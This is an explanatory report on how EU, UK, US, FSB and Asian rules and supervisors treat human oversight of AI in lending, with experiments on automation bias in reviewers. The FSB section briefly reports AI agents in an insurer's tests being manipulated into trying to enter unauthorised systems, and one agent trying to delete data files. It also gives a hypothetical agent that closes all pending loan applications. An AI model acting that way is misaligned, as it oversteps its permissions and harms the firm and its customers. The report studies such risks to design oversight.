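The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include systems for evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, but not systems for detecting financial fraud. The law firm William Fry explains that a credit-scoring system is high-risk whatever other functions it has, so a lender could not avoid the rules by adding a budgeting tool. The credit-scoring entry covers only people, so it excludes models that score companies.

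The European Commission's *Article 14* (text as amended to July 2026) requires high-risk systems to enable their human overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. How much of this a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting.

None of this requires an officer to open a particular applicant's file. A lender could perhaps satisfy Article 14 with a small team that monitors approvals and can halt the system, if that were proportionate to the risk. Article 26 also requires the lender itself, as the system's user, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

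Article 14 does require one fixed human check, for remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by her face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work. The Act treats it differently when a lender compares an applicant's selfie with her passport only to confirm that she is who she claims to be.

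The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A private lender's system already in use by then will come under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption may not last long, since lenders replace their models fairly often. For the next year, Article 22 is still an EU lender's most pressing legal concern about human involvement in credit scoring.

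### Accountability without a required review

Some rules also require financial firms to name a responsible person but let them choose their own controls. Under the UK's senior managers regime, a bank must record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A head of lending might show that she took such steps by testing the AI system before launch, setting limits on loan size and reading a monthly report on errors. The regime does not require her or anyone else to approve individual loans.

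Managers may still add approvals to protect themselves, because it is hard to predict what a regulator will accept as reasonable. Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* (2026) describes a January 2026 report in which a parliamentary committee asked the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to explain, by the end of the year, what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The authority said it planned to publish more guidance on AI. The lender's record of why each checkpoint exists should list these approvals as its own precautions, not legal requirements.

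### An officer who always follows the score

Suppose an officer must approve every recommendation an AI system makes, and in one year she confirms 998 of the 1,000 refusals it proposes. Her name is on every file, but it isn't clear that she made any of the decisions herself.

In the UK, her signature alone would probably not be enough. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is the data protection regulator's draft guidance on the test. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the draft requires a decision-maker who has real authority, understands the basis of the automated output, and can challenge or override it. Rubber-stamping a recommendation does not qualify. The guidance may still change, since ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) was still calling it "forthcoming" on 13 November.

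The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also has a looser test, only for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The officer had 1,000 such opportunities, so her refusals would not count as entirely automated. Parliament could have used the same wording for lenders but required meaningful involvement instead, which makes it hard to argue that the power to reject a decision is enough.

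EU law probably leads to a similar result, though less certainly. In SCHUFA, the CJEU considered what usually happened after a poor score, not just the lender's formal role. But the case concerned a separate agency, and the court did not have to define what a lender's own employee must do for a decision to count as hers. It also did not distinguish between banks that follow a score out of habit and banks that examine each file and then agree with the score.

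Agreement in 998 cases out of 1,000 does not prove that the officer was careless, because the AI system may have been right nearly every time. To check, the lender could ask a second officer to decide 200 of the refusals she confirmed, without showing him the score. If he would have approved 20 of them, her agreement looks like habit, but if he would have approved none, she may have been doing her job well.

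The lender should also look at the conditions the reviewer works under. She has little real authority if she must write a page of justification to depart from the score but nothing to follow it, or if only her manager can approve a loan the system would refuse. Notes that cite facts the system did not have are better evidence of her involvement.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment screening tools as support for human decisions. The regulator's evidence suggested that the tools were often making the decisions in practice, without meaningful human involvement. A lender in the same position could pay for 1,000 reviews and still break the law. Because it believes that a person decided, it may never have told applicants that the decision was automated or given them a way to contest it.

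### Does a required review have to improve accuracy?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a well-known criticism of laws like these, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion over the algorithm's advice, and others require that human input be meaningful. Green argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies may also do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm and then blame front-line staff for its errors.

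Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case before adoption. A private lender has no equivalent public review, but it can still ask for the evidence before it relies on an officer to catch errors. The survey covers the content of policies but not how well reviewers perform under each one, so its argument depends on separate experiments on how well people check algorithms.

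Defenders of human review reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge significant decisions made by AI, partly because this respects their dignity. Suppose a loan applicant's record shows missed payments on an account she shared with her former husband, and she wants to explain this to someone who can understand and must respond. She may have a claim to that conversation even if loan officers overall predict defaults no better than the AI system does.

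Aziz Huq is more sceptical in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might often serve people better. This seems right for many complaints. If the system misread a pay slip, the applicant mainly wants the correct figure and a new result, and software could provide both within a minute. It is less convincing when an applicant accepts the figures but thinks the lender should make an exception for her, because somebody with the authority to make exceptions then has to consider her reasons.

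The argument from dignity doesn't justify having an officer who always follows the score. An applicant who explains her circumstances to someone who can't change the result has arguably received less respect than one who gets an honest automated refusal. If the officer can change the result, the argument mostly supports recourse, because an applicant can be heard just as well after a refusal as before it.

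But recourse helps only the people who use it. An applicant who reads the language poorly, works two jobs or assumes that banks never reverse a refusal is unlikely to appeal, even though her case may be just as strong as that of someone who does. A lender can compare the people who appeal with the people it refuses. If some groups rarely appeal, the lender has a reason to let an officer decide before the refusal goes out, even where the law requires only recourse.

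## Read what financial supervisors expect of human oversight

Besides meeting its legal duties, a lender has to satisfy its supervisors, the public authorities that inspect banks and other financial firms. Their examiners ask for records and interview staff, and they can tell a bank to fix a weakness without proof that it broke a law. Most authorities that have addressed human oversight of AI let firms decide where to involve people but expect them to explain their decisions. Hong Kong's authorities are the main exception because they require a human check for some uses of generative AI.

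### How guidance differs from law

A firm must follow the law even if it has found a better method. Guidance describes how a supervisor thinks a well-run firm would manage a risk, and a firm can usually do something else if it can show that its own method works. For example, a lender might prove that its automated refusals are more accurate than an officer's. That proof may be a good defence if only guidance recommends that an officer decide every refusal, but not if the law requires it.

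Supervisors differ in how firmly they expect banks to follow guidance on model risk, the risk of harm from a faulty or misused model. US banking agencies issued new guidance in April 2026. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, stated in Bulletin 2026-13 that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". An examiner could presumably still criticise the bad loans that a poor model produced. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is firmer with banks. Addleshaw Goddard describes the PRA's statement on model risk, in force since May 2024, as a "live supervisory expectation with enforcement bite".

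The UK's other main financial supervisor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), publishes examples of good and poor practice under rules that already bind firms. A firm's departure from an example is not itself a breach, but the same conduct may breach the rule the example illustrates.

### The Financial Stability Board adds approval triggers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026), a draft released for comment, offers a "menu" of 12 practices for all types of financial firm. The tenth is human oversight, which the FSB wanted firms to match to five features of each AI use: its importance to the firm, its risk, its autonomy, its complexity, and how well people can explain its results. Software that sorts a loan applicant's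 documents would rank low on most of these, while an AI agent that negotiates repayments with borrowers who have lost their jobs would rank high on nearly all.

The draft set out six forms of human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. They range from a person approving every decision, to people handling only the exceptions, to high-level command. The FSB also included "kill switches" to stop a system immediately and ways for customers to contest a result. A fixed checkpoint, selective review and limits set in advance by a credit committee could therefore all count as human oversight, so a bank that claims to follow the FSB still has to specify which one it uses for which task.

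The FSB published its final version on 15 October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two additions. The FSB now calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses, and it recommends clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek a person's approval. It leaves firms to choose the triggers. For example, a lender might require an agent to get approval before it pays a loan into an account that the borrower has never used.

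It also dropped advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The comparison had some practical value, since employees have identities, limited authority and a manager. Freshfields noted, in discussing the June draft, that some firms already apply similar controls to agents. They give each agent its own identifier, require human approval before it deals with external systems, and restrict transactions that involve customers' money.

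A manager can go wrong by extending trust to an agent as she would to a clerk. After six good months she might let a clerk make larger payments, because someone careful with small sums is usually careful with large ones and will query a strange instruction. According to The Express Tribune, the FSB warns that agents reason differently from people and may take a goal to mean something nobody intended. An agent told to clear a backlog of incomplete loan applications might close them all. An agent's good record on routine cases is therefore weaker evidence than a clerk's for removing human approval of unusual ones.

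The FSB attributed the changes to comments on its draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks. In a case study from DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found during testing that agents could be manipulated into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. An approval trigger helps in such a case only if other software enforces it, as the *Bank-World* tests showed for payments.

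The FSB also lists the loss of staff skills among the risks of AI. This risk is relevant to triggers, which send staff the unusual cases after AI has taken over the ordinary ones they used to learn from.

All 12 practices remain voluntary, and a small lender may need only some of them. But the law firm Skadden, in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), expected the draft practices to influence how national supervisors work. Examiners may therefore ask a bank active in several countries about the FSB's recommendations.

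### US examiners start from the consequences

The April guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it can apply to only part of the process for a single loan application. It covers the statistical model that estimates the applicant's chance of default, but not the generative system that drafts the refusal notice or an agent that follows up on missing documents. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argued that existing departments, from procurement to internal audit, would have to update their assumptions for machines that act without being asked.

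Later in the year, the OCC produced a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to the systems the April guidance leaves out. Following an executive order, the OCC calls all AI "Super Intelligence", however capable the system is. The framework has sixteen components, including one on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, and an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers. The OCC presents the framework as an aid to examiners' judgement. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk and does not require banks to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept.

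The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A use with serious consequences may warrant less autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent testing. The OCC uses permissive wording throughout ("could", "may warrant"), so a bank chooses where to put people, and an examiner can question the choice.

The OCC suggests that banks classify risk by its consequences, how much authority they have delegated to the system, and the degree of human oversight, more than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. A lender that adds approvals to its newest AI system should therefore also review the old script that releases loan money.

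If a bank counts human oversight when it rates a task's risk, it may then use the lower rating to justify weakening that oversight. Suppose it rates automated refusals as moderate risk because an officer approves each one, then gives her only thirty seconds per file because the risk is moderate. The bank can avoid this by first rating the task as if nobody reviewed it, and then showing how much the review reduces the risk.

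The framework groups its components under six headings, and human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls appear under two of them. They help prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions under "Control", and help establish who monitors the system and who is accountable for its use under "Oversight". One officer may do both jobs, but a bank needs different evidence for each. It can show control by demonstrating that payments cannot be made without the officer's approval, but it needs records of what the officer monitored, noticed and changed to show oversight.

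The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and notes that a person reviewed, edited and approved it. If a bank's file contained the same statement, an examiner would probably ask what the person had changed.

The ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports that Michael Hsu, then the agency's acting comptroller, compared AI in banking to electronic trading. In both, he said, people first use the technology for information, then as a co-pilot, and finally as an agent that acts. Hsu wanted banks to put controls between these phases. This applies when a lender's software supplier adds a "send" button to a tool that used to only draft letters. The button moves the tool from assisting to acting, even though the update may look minor, and someone at the lender should have to approve that change based on evidence.

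### The UK offers examples and keeps its rules

The FCA has decided against AI-specific rules. Firms welcomed this but found it hard to tell how existing rules apply to new uses of AI, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of good and poor practices drawn from its supervision, contact with industry and AI testing programmes. The page covers the treatment of customers (including vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which means keeping services running when something fails.

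The rule behind the first area is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A count of human approvals is therefore less persuasive as evidence of compliance. Suppose an officer signs every AI-written letter about missed payments, but borrowers still don't understand what they owe or whom to call. The lender probably has a problem under the Duty despite the officer's review. It might do better to test the letters on twenty borrowers and have the officer spend the time helping people who call.

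The UK approach focuses mainly on responsibility. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or use agents. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A head of lending therefore cannot answer a complaint by saying that the agent or its vendor made the decision.

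She will also need evidence that her controls work. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises firms to have evidence of how AI governance works in practice, which a policy document alone does not provide. The FCA may soon ask for this evidence. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, lawyers expect the regulator to take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

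The FCA has also considered how people's roles may change. In January 2026 it launched a review of AI in retail financial services, led by Sheldon Mills. The Mills Review describes an "autonomy spectrum" along which people gradually stop doing tasks themselves and instead set boundaries, grant permissions and oversee results. The law firm TLT, in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, lists five roles, beginning with these three:

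- Operator: the person uses AI as a tool.
- Collaborator: the person and the AI plan and act together.
- Consultant: the AI compares options and makes a recommendation.

In 2025, the researchers Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale that begins with the same three role names. Its last two roles are *approver*, whom the agent consults only in risky or previously specified situations, and *observer*, who watches and can stop the agent.

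The spectrum describes a direction of change, but it isn't guidance on which position a firm should choose. A lender will probably occupy several positions at once. For example, an officer might use AI as a tool in hardship calls while software handles small approvals within limits set by a committee. Treating the far end as the goal for every task would be a mistake.

Freshfields (2026) reports the Review's finding that consumer demand for AI seems strongest where decisions are complex or high-stakes, such as debt advice, pensions and investments. This makes the choice harder, because mistakes in these areas also cost customers the most. Freshfields adds that accountability, human oversight and redress become considerably more complex as firms delegate work to AI instead of using it to assist. Even so, the existing regimes for senior managers and consumers will not change, according to A&O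 Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, although the law firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI.

### Singapore rates each use, and Hong Kong prescribes some checks

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on AI risk in October 2026. In its November 2025 draft, it proposed that firms list their AI uses and rate each one on possible impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Firms would then set human oversight and other controls according to the rating. Rating reliance separately is helpful because the same credit score poses a different risk when it determines the outcome of an application than when an officer reads it alongside six other documents.

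Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission went further in a November 2024 circular on generative AI language models. It treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these uses, a firm must have a person review the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The firm must also validate the model and test whether small changes in the wording of a question alter the answer.

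This checkpoint is fixed, but it applies only to the high-risk group. A client who asks a chatbot at midnight whether to sell a bond cannot get an immediate recommendation unless someone is awake to review it, so the broker may prefer to have AI prepare a draft for a human adviser. The required review is also narrow. A reviewer could confirm the bond's price, yield and maturity date without considering whether the bond suits a client who needs her money next year. The broker has to check suitability as well.

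The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises banks, issued a circular on customer-facing generative AI in August 2024. It expects banks to keep a person in the loop during the early stage of deployment, when the system's errors are still unknown. Banks still have to decide when that stage is over, and it would be wise to write down beforehand what results would justify ending the human check, since reaching a deadline is not evidence that the system is accurate.

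| Authority | Where people stand | Who chooses the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board | More oversight for higher-risk uses, and approval of agents' actions at set triggers | The firm, by level of risk |
| US agencies, April 2026 guidance | Does not cover generative AI or agents | The bank |
| OCC examiner framework | More direct oversight may suit uses with serious consequences | The bank, which should be ready to justify its choice |
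| UK Financial Conduct Authority | Existing duties apply, and senior managers answer for the result | The firm, which should be ready to justify its choice |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (2025 draft) | Oversight follows the rating of each use | The firm, by level of risk |
| Hong Kong securities regulator | A person reviews high-risk generated output before the client sees it | The regulator for high-risk uses, and otherwise the firm |
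| Hong Kong banking regulator | A person stays in the loop early in customer-facing use | The regulator at first, and later the bank |

### Officials' doubts and the industry's reply

Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB had suggested that overall accountability is a more important safeguard than a person in the loop. There is a good case for this view, because a senior manager can retrain the model, hire more staff or stop the product, while an officer who approves AI recommendations all day cannot. The manager also has a strong reason to do so if the regulator will hold her responsible.

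But accountability works mainly after the event. Holding someone accountable can't recover money that an agent has sent to a fraudster, and it does little about mistakes that nobody discovers, such as refusing an applicant who would have repaid. The FSB's October recommendations can be read as addressing that weakness, since they add approvals at the points where an agent could do serious harm. They are compatible with what the officials suggested in May, because an accountable manager could choose those points and would have to explain her choice if a payment went wrong.

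Many industry bodies responded to the FSB's draft, including the Global Financial Markets Association, which welcomed the consultation in its letter of 21 July (GFMA, 2026). The FSB (2026) also lists American, German and Spanish banking associations, insurers and the AI Standards Lab as respondents. The draft disclaimed any "prescriptive approach", and the final practices still let firms choose their own checkpoints, although the FSB strengthened the part on agents.

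A firm that uses that freedom has to supply the reasons that a rule would otherwise have provided. In its response to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the British industry body TheCityUK reported that some members saw value in non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to be based on clearly defined problems supported by evidence. A large bank has specialists who can write a justification for each task, but a lender with thirty staff may find it cheaper to have an officer approve everything, even where that does little for its customers.

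### A record for one task

A bank can prepare for an examiner by keeping a short record of each task in which it uses AI. No authority prescribes a format, but the OCC's six headings make a convenient one. The hypothetical record below covers a task in which AI reads an applicant's income from her pay slips and a clerk looks only at files with a problem. Selective review needs a better explanation than a fixed checkpoint does, because the examiner will want to know why nobody looks at the other files.

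| Heading | Entry in the record | Evidence the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The system reads pay slips and enters one monthly income figure. It may not contact applicants or approve loans. | The system's permissions, with the date of the last change |
| Risk | Moderate if nobody checks. A wrong figure could lead to a wrong refusal or a loan the applicant cannot afford. | The rating, its author, and past errors with their effects |
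| Control | The file goes to a clerk if a page is unreadable or two documents differ by more than $10. The application cannot proceed until she enters a figure. | A log of stopped files, and a test showing that the block works |
| Oversight | The head of document processing, by name, with a named deputy. She can switch the system off. | Her monthly reports and the changes she ordered |
| Resilience | If the system fails, clerks read the pay slips by hand. For 400 applications at four minutes each, this takes about 27 hours a week. | The result of the last practice day |
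| Assurance | Each month a second clerk reads 100 files that no clerk checked, without seeing the system's figures. | The errors found, and what the bank did about them |

The American Banker piece asks whether a bank could name the person accountable for each agent in its critical processes, "not the committee, not the function, the human", without first making a phone call. A record would fail that test if its "Oversight" entry named only "the lending team" or a manager who has since left.

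The bank should add two entries that the six headings do not clearly cover. The first is any legal duty that applies to the task, with the date someone last checked it. The second is the reason for placing the clerk where she is, along with the main alternative the bank rejected, which here is having a clerk check every file. The bank might reject that alternative because two documents usually expose a misreading and the monthly sample has found few errors among the unchecked files. If the sample later finds many, the reason no longer holds, and the manager can see which decision she has to reopen.

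An examiner can test such a record in a few minutes. She picks an application from last month in which the pay slip and the bank statement disagreed, and asks for its log. The log should show when the system stopped, which clerk opened the file, what figure the clerk entered and when the application moved on. If the application moved on before the clerk opened the file, the bank is not applying the control it has documented.

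## Judge what a fixed human review will catch

A log can record that a clerk opened a file before the application moved on, but not whether she would have noticed a wrong figure in it. A lender that relies on a fixed checkpoint needs to estimate the *catch rate*, which is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer finds and corrects, and the number of *wrong overrides*, which are changes that make a correct AI output incorrect. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 file out of 100 and an officer wrongly changes 2 of the correct ones. Even if she catches the bad file, the lender ends up with two errors instead of one.

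### How a careful officer misses an error

Suppose an applicant's March pay slip includes her annual bonus, and the AI system enters the total as her ordinary monthly income. It then recommends a loan she cannot afford. An officer has to approve the recommendation and can open the pay slip with one click.

By the time she reaches this file, she has approved a long run of good ones. If the system is wrong once in 200 files and she reviews 40 a day, she sees about one error a week. On most days a careful search finds nothing, so she gets little practice at recognising mistakes. If she misses one, she may not find out until months later, when the borrower stops paying and she has forgotten the file.

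The figure on her screen also changes how she reads the pay slip. People who have seen a number tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Working from the slip alone, the officer would have to decide which payments count as regular income. With the AI's figure in front of her, she only looks for that figure on the slip, and she finds it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgements more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards.

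What she catches also depends on the queue. With five minutes for a file she might read every line of the slip, but with ninety seconds she reads the summary. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people skip independent checks most when they have a lot else to attend to. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a problem for a lender because software could often do the easy checks without her.

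The officer also knows she is not the only safeguard. A clerk handled the documents, the vendor tested the system, and an auditor will sample some files later. Each of them may be counting on her. The University of Kent post *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes how having a reviewer can make everyone feel that somebody has dealt with the risk.

Researchers writing for SERVSIG, a network of academics who study services, report six related experiments with more than 1,300 people. People accepted AI output unchecked mainly because nobody held them accountable for checking it. Overconfidence in AI and lack of skill mattered less. The experiments concerned people who expected no one to check *their* work, which is slightly different from assuming that a colleague has already checked the AI's, though an officer could easily do both.

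### Automation bias and declining vigilance

The officer may miss the bonus in two ways. She may see the word "bonus" on the pay slip but accept the AI's figure because she assumes the system knows how to treat it, which is automation bias. Or she may look at the slip at four in the afternoon without taking it in. This is *declining vigilance*, in which people become less able to notice rare signals the longer they watch for them.

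Vigilance research is the older of the two fields. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Fitts and colleagues warned soon afterwards that people make poor monitors.

Research on automation bias followed as computers entered cockpits. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Skitka and others, in which people on a simulated flight followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. In another simulator experiment, every pilot who received a false alert to shut off an engine did so, though they all insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power. Boredom is a poor explanation, since an engine alert gets a pilot's full attention.

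The two problems overlap, and a tired officer is probably more willing to trust the machine. A lender can still partly separate them by looking at when and how its officers miss known errors. If officers catch fewer errors in the last hour of a shift than in the first, declining vigilance is a likely cause. If they miss the same kind of error early in the shift, with the contradicting document open, more breaks will not help much.

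Bankers began to raise both problems in 2026. In June, Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders and industry observers had started to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss the mistakes of models that are usually right. In October, Campbell (2026) described in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'* warnings from bank leaders and academics that AI programs reinforce bad decisions and make people's thinking more alike. Crosman's workers have mostly stopped looking, while people who surrender their judgement may look closely and still defer to the AI.

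One expert quoted in American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI* compared generative AI tools to summer interns who never tire, but the person who reads their work gets tired.

An article in ABA Banking Journal (2025), a US banking trade magazine, insists that human experts, not another AI agent, must review AI work. But in its lending example, a person steps in at certain thresholds or checks a sample of the algorithm's decisions. This is selective review as defined here, so firmly defending human expertise does not necessarily mean wanting a checkpoint on every case.

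### Experiments on people who review AI output

The largest of the recent experiments used a task much like reading pay slips. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on the same documents. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which contained an error.

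People's accuracy in judging a figure depended heavily on what was wrong with it. The loan examples in the table are invented for comparison.

| The AI's figure | Correct judgements | A similar figure on a loan file |
|---|---|---|
| Had a slip in it, such as two confused digits | 82% | Income of $3,240 entered as $3,420 |
| Came from the wrong year or category | About 77% | Last year's salary entered as this year's |
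| Broke the rules for what counts | 31% | An annual bonus entered as regular income |
| Was correct, though only someone who knew the rules could tell | 21% | A lodger's rent, rightly included |

The last row comes from a single table, where nearly four in five people made a wrong override. A lender that tests its officers only with swapped digits would get a misleadingly high catch rate and learn little about the bonus.

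Some of the other results were unexpected. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, and it made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. People who disliked AI missed fewer errors but also wrongly overrode the AI more often. Participants spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones (54 and 55 seconds on average), so the time an officer spends on a file is weak evidence that she noticed anything wrong.

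Beck and colleagues stress that people flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the right figure themselves. But these people also made fewer wrong overrides, and overall accuracy was 68% with the extra typing and 66% without it. The extra effort seems to have discouraged bad corrections along with good ones, so the drop in flagged errors alone isn't a strong argument against requiring it.

These were online workers with no special knowledge of emissions accounting. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of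 the six cases.

Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on the quality of their reasoning, while those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in each group chose to use it.

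Long experience helps more than a course does, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A lender should therefore hesitate to assign new staff to its checkpoint on the theory that the AI has already done the difficult part.

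The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination rather than factual mistakes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants for a loan or a job, twelve times each. Some decided alone, while others saw grades from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but those people followed it as often as the other group followed the fair AI.

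Few of these professionals simply followed the AI. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more in the experiment by following the AI throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the problem *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still influenced their choices, since professionals working alone had favoured women and those using the generic AI favoured men. An officer can therefore disagree with an AI system often and still pass on its bias, so a lender cannot cite frequent overrides as proof that its review protects anyone.

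In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If an AI system has learned its bias from a lender's past decisions, the lender's officers may well find the system's recommendations normal. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that oversight needs to involve the whole organisation, including continuous monitoring of results, rather than rest on individuals alone.

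Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether people improve a recommendation when they can change it. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test, based on nine facts about each teenager. Participants who had to submit the recommendation they received were off by 17.4 percentiles on average, while those who could adjust it were off by 18.0.

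The small loss of accuracy is less worrying for a lender than where people intervened. They changed 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60% of those with the largest errors, and their changes to the latter were smaller. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an "emergency brake". The test was hard because the participants had the same nine facts as the statistical model. If those facts made a teenager look ordinary, the participants had no way to telephone and ask for more information.

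Some evidence from ordinary clinical work points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who had not. A computer trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors who received the assessment evidently did not copy it, but nobody had planted errors, so the trial cannot show what they would have caught.

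Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) note how little researchers know about human review under real conditions, so a lender has to decide how far to trust laboratory results. I expect the experiments overstate catch rates, for one reason: errors were common in them. In the Pakistani trial, half of the flawed advice group's cases contained an error, as did four of the seven scored tables in Beck's experiment. A loan officer who meets one error a week has much less reason to stay suspicious. In her favour, she knows her products and her town, she can ask the applicant a question, and her own job may suffer if the loan fails.

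### 1.2 seconds per claim

The clearest documented case of review in name only is at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software marked a claim for denial when the test or treatment was not on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then signed the denials, usually in batches, which a former Cigna doctor said took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

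Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, which would have kept nearly 80 doctors busy full time for those two months. Anyone at Cigna could have worked out that nobody was reading the files by comparing the number of claims with the number of doctors.

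Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they affected who paid and did not deny anyone care. A former executive who helped design the system defended it as cheaper than hiring the many additional doctors needed to read every file.

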